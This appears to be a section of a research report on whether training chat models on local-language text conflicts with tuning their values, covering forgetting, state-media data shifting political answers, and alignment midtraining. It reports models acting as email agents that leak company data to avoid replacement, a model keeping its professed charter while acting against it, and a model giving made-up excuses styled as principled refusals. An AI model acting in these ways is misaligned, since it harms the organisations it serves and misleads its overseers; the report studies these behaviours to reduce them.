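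### Language training after chat training

The Estonian team trained its model on raw text first and taught it to chat afterwards. A developer who starts from a finished chat model adds the raw text after chat training, which can undo some of what the model learned from that training.

Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, measured this loss in OLMo 2 Instruct, an open chat model. They trained a separate copy on each of five languages (Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo), using 200 million tokens of raw text per language, about a fiftieth of the amount used in the Basque run. The table shows English scores for the version with 7 billion weights. The 200-million-token columns are averages over the five languages, and the 20-million-token column is for Igbo only.

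| Test | Before | 200M tokens | 20M tokens | 200M tokens, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (share of chat answers preferred to GPT-4's) | 32.6 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 27.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 67.5 | 45.6 | 64.5 | 66.9 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 79.6 | 60.8 | 68.5 | 75.2 |
| Safety tests | 85.1 | 79.7 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 61.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 60.6 |

Chat quality fell by two-thirds, while knowledge and safety fell by only 4 to 5 points. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the safety score fell by 8 points and the instruction-following score (IFEval) by 31. Training on raw text therefore badly damages chat behaviour, but it weakens safety without erasing it.

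The models may still have some of the chat ability they seem to have lost. When asked in English how to look after a wooden table, one Igbo-trained model replied in a mixture of English and Igbo. Under one of the training methods that Yamaguchi and colleagues compared, 17 percent of answers to English prompts mixed languages this way.

Their own method, source-shielded updates, produced the last column of the table. Before language training, it runs 500 of the model's original chat examples through the network and gives every weight a score:

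score = size of the weight × strength of the signal it receives.

It then adds up the scores in each column of a weight matrix, freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals, and trains the rest on the new language. The partly frozen models did slightly better than the fully trained ones on reading comprehension in the new languages (40.3 versus 39.3 percent). Models can therefore learn the language without most of the damage to chat behaviour. There is still a trade-off, because Igbo exam scores dropped sharply once more than about 37 percent of the columns were frozen.

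None of these tests covers contested topics, so they don't show whether the models' stances changed. Stances are probably vulnerable too, since models such as the WildChat-trained Llama learned to stay neutral on immigration during chat training. Liu and colleagues also found that a preference is easier to undo if training had earlier reversed it. A government that tunes a foreign chat model's values and then trains it on local text risks losing some of the new values along with the chat skills.

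But while this is a reason to do value tuning last, it doesn't limit how far values can change. Preference optimization took the Estonian team 26 GPU-hours, so repeating it takes little compute. The problem is harder for a country that must start from a finished chat model and has no chat examples in its own language, the situation Yamaguchi and colleagues had in mind. Even then, the developer can protect the important weights or repeat the value tuning in English.

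### When the model barely knows the language

To learn values from examples in Igbo, a model has to understand Igbo. Before its language training, OLMo 2 7B answered 88 percent of reading questions correctly in English but only 30 percent in Igbo, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. After 200 million tokens of Igbo, the shielded model reached 40 percent. A model that understands so little might memorize the wording of an answer about inheritance or marriage, but it seems unlikely to be able to apply the underlying view to a new question.

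The one-cost view is strongest when a country needs heavy language training before its value examples can work. If that training damages the model's capabilities too much, value tuning in the language has to wait. The amount of damage depends on how the model is trained, though. The Basque model trained with English text kept nearly all of its in-context learning.

None of the studies described so far tested this directly by giving copies of a weak model different amounts of language training before the same value tuning. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest evidence, from an experiment that used documents instead of examples.

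The researchers started from Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one copy on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy the same chat training in English and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the answer from a copy given only the chat training.

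After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy".

Waight and colleagues measure the training data in articles. If an article averages 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, 6,400 articles contain 6 to 13 million tokens, about as many as a value-tuning run. Even 64,000 articles would contain less than one-eightieth of the tokens in the Basque run. So a model's political answers in a language it is weak in can change without heavy training in that language.

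The result has limits as evidence about values:

- The 80 percent figure counts how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so many small shifts could produce it.
- The team chose Llama 2 13B partly because it was unlikely to produce random words in Chinese. OLMo's Igbo may be much worse.
- The model saw the articles after all its other pretraining, and Waight and colleagues warn that recent text probably has more influence than earlier text.
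- Favourability says nothing about whether the model lost other skills.

The experiment also gives some support to the claim that local text changes values. Ordinary Chinese web pages, from a sample that excluded state-coordinated news, also made the answers more favourable, though less than scripted news did. A developer who doesn't filter web text this way would also take in state-written material. In CulturaX, a public training dataset, 1.6 percent of almost 190 million Chinese documents shared long passages with state-scripted or state-curated media. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

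A national web corpus is therefore a biased sample of what people in the country believe. Waight and colleagues compared commercial models' answers in English with their answers in the main languages of 37 countries. The local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government in countries where the press was less free. A developer who trains a model on such text to give it local values may mostly be giving it the government's values.

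### When the values have to work in new situations

Value tuning has less effect on questions its training examples don't cover. One possible remedy is to train the model first on documents that explain the values, then on examples of how to act on them. Researchers call the first step midtraining because it comes between pretraining and chat training. It uses the same next-token training as language adaptation, so it could cause the same kind of forgetting.

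Training documents probably affect a model's political stances. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the stances in training data with those of the resulting models on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, and found a correlation of 0.88. Most of the models already showed this pattern before any chat training. However, the stances in the different pretraining datasets were very similar, so the study can't show what would happen if a developer changed the mixture.

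In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. The effect weakened but survived later training.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training documents can determine what a model learns from the same examples. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a taste for certain cheeses. The reason given was affordability in the first copy's documents and American origin in the second's. They then trained both copies on identical chats expressing that taste. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

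They also tested two Qwen models with 32 billion weights in a more serious setting. Each model acted as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The documents, which totalled 41 million tokens, explained why a model should not put its own survival first. Training on the documents and chat examples reduced harmful behaviour from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5 and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3. Without the documents, training on chat examples with written-out reasoning reduced it to 48 and 14 percent respectively.

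Documents helped, but they weren't always essential. Li and colleagues varied the number of chat examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero harmful behaviour without any documents. Adding documents let it get similar results with about a tenth as many of these examples.

Google DeepMind tried a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash, training it on documents and chats that showed the model having desirable traits. Chats alone improved its behaviour in all four kinds of test, even though these were very different from the training. Documents helped on most tests and often added to the effect of the chats. In early attempts, the model could describe the traits after training on the documents but did not reliably show them in conversation.

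**How long the values last.** Training on documents might be worth a considerable loss of capability if it made values durable. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of this training can be fragile. They invented a shipping company whose AI clerks assign crews to voyages, either by a fairness charter or by the lowest price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules picked the same crew.

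When the rules disagreed, this model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for a model that had read unrelated documents. But replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew lowered the figure to 13 percent, and increasing the document training to a billion tokens raised it only to 17 percent. The model could still recite the charter and said it preferred rules to profit, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the change.

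The result was less stark when Baines and colleagues repeated the company email experiment with Qwen2.5. With 2 percent conflicting examples, harmful behaviour reached 31 percent in the model that had read the documents and 65 percent in the one that had not. With 20 percent conflicting examples, the documents no longer kept harmful behaviour below the original model's level.

### Are the document sets large enough to cause forgetting?

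OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the largest of these experiments that also reports general skills after full training. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini, an older reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, with no other text mixed in, and then trained it to reason about maths, code and other subjects.

| Study | Model | Document training | General skills afterwards |
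|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B | 41 million tokens | No scores in their summary |
| Baines and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million tokens | MMLU about the same, IFEval slightly lower |
| OpenAI | Similar in size to o4-mini | 340 million tokens | No significant difference in science or programming |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash | Not disclosed | Mostly unchanged in the final models |

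These sets are much smaller than a language corpus. The Basque run was about 250 times as large as Li and colleagues' training and 30 times as large as OpenAI's. But they are still large enough to damage a chat model, since OLMo's chat score nearly halved after 20 million tokens of Igbo.

Google DeepMind ran into this danger in its early attempts, when it spent weeks without getting good results from documents and frequently saw what it calls "severe capability regressions". It suspects that starting from a pretrained model instead of a chat model helped, because a pretrained model has no chat behaviour for the documents to damage. It also found that mixing ordinary chat data into the later fine-tuning prevented losses. Without that data, Google DeepMind sometimes accidentally made the model worse at using software tools, and the model then produced made-up excuses that looked like principled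 refusals.

Baines and colleagues also started from pretrained models and mixed their documents with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. OpenAI used only the documents, but the reasoning training that followed may have restored any capability lost by training on them. The reasoning training also removed most of the benefit. The models trained on documents about good and bad AI behaviour still differed on questions closely related to the documents, but not consistently in realistic conversations or tasks.

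These results suggest that value documents need not reduce capability much if the developer uses them before chat training. However, the documents in these experiments were mostly or entirely in English. If a country wrote 41 million tokens of value documents in Igbo, the model would learn both the language and the values in the same training run. Any forgetting would result from both, so a single budget for capability loss makes sense in this case. Since another model usually writes such documents, the country could also have them written in English, at the risk that the values carry over less well into Igbo.

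### The experiment that would separate the costs

A two-by-two experiment could settle much of this. A team would make four versions of one base model: one with continued pretraining in the local language, one with value tuning, one with both and one with neither. All four would get the same ordinary chat training before any value tuning, because chat data can change stances by itself. The team would test capability and values after every stage.

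For capability, the team would calculate the extra loss from combining the two kinds of training, as suggested earlier for the British model. For values, let V be the share of answers that take the intended stance. Then

interaction = (V with both − V with language training only) − (V with value tuning only − V with neither).

In an invented example, value tuning raises V from 0.20 to 0.60 in the model without language training, and from 0.25 to 0.66 in the model with it. The interaction is 0.41 − 0.40 = 0.01, so language training barely changes how much value tuning raises V.

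The one-cost view comes in two versions, and they predict opposite results:

| View | Value tuning without language training | Value tuning after language training | Extra capability loss from combining them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The costs are separate | Works | Works about equally well | Near zero |
| Deep value change needs local text | Works poorly, especially on new questions | Works better | Could be zero |
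| Both draw on one limited budget | Works | Works less well, or costs more skill | Clearly above zero |

A positive interaction would not be enough to show that capability loss limits value change. Language training might help value tuning because the model now understands the examples, with little loss of capability.

To tell these apart, the team could train one version of the model on the local language mixed with English and another on the local language alone, as in the Basque experiments, so that only the second loses its in-context learning. If value tuning worked equally well in both, the loss of in-context learning would not be what limits it. If it worked only in the first, that would be the best evidence yet for the one-cost view. The team should ask the value questions in both languages.

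Baines and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with value documents in place of local-language text. They repeated the cheese study on six models, training each with the documents, the chats, both or neither, and calculated the same interaction for each of the two values. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The largest interaction for pro-American values was 0.16, in Llama, but Llama showed no such effect for affordability. Documents and chats therefore sometimes reinforce each other, but not reliably. Each result came from a single training run.

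That calculation measures values, not capability, and the documents taught no new language. None of the language-adaptation studies described so far has results for all four cells either. The Estonian team is well placed to get them because it already has the base model, a version trained on mixed text and one trained on Estonian alone. At the team's own rates, giving all three the same chat training and then the same value tuning would take about 800 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what its main language training took.
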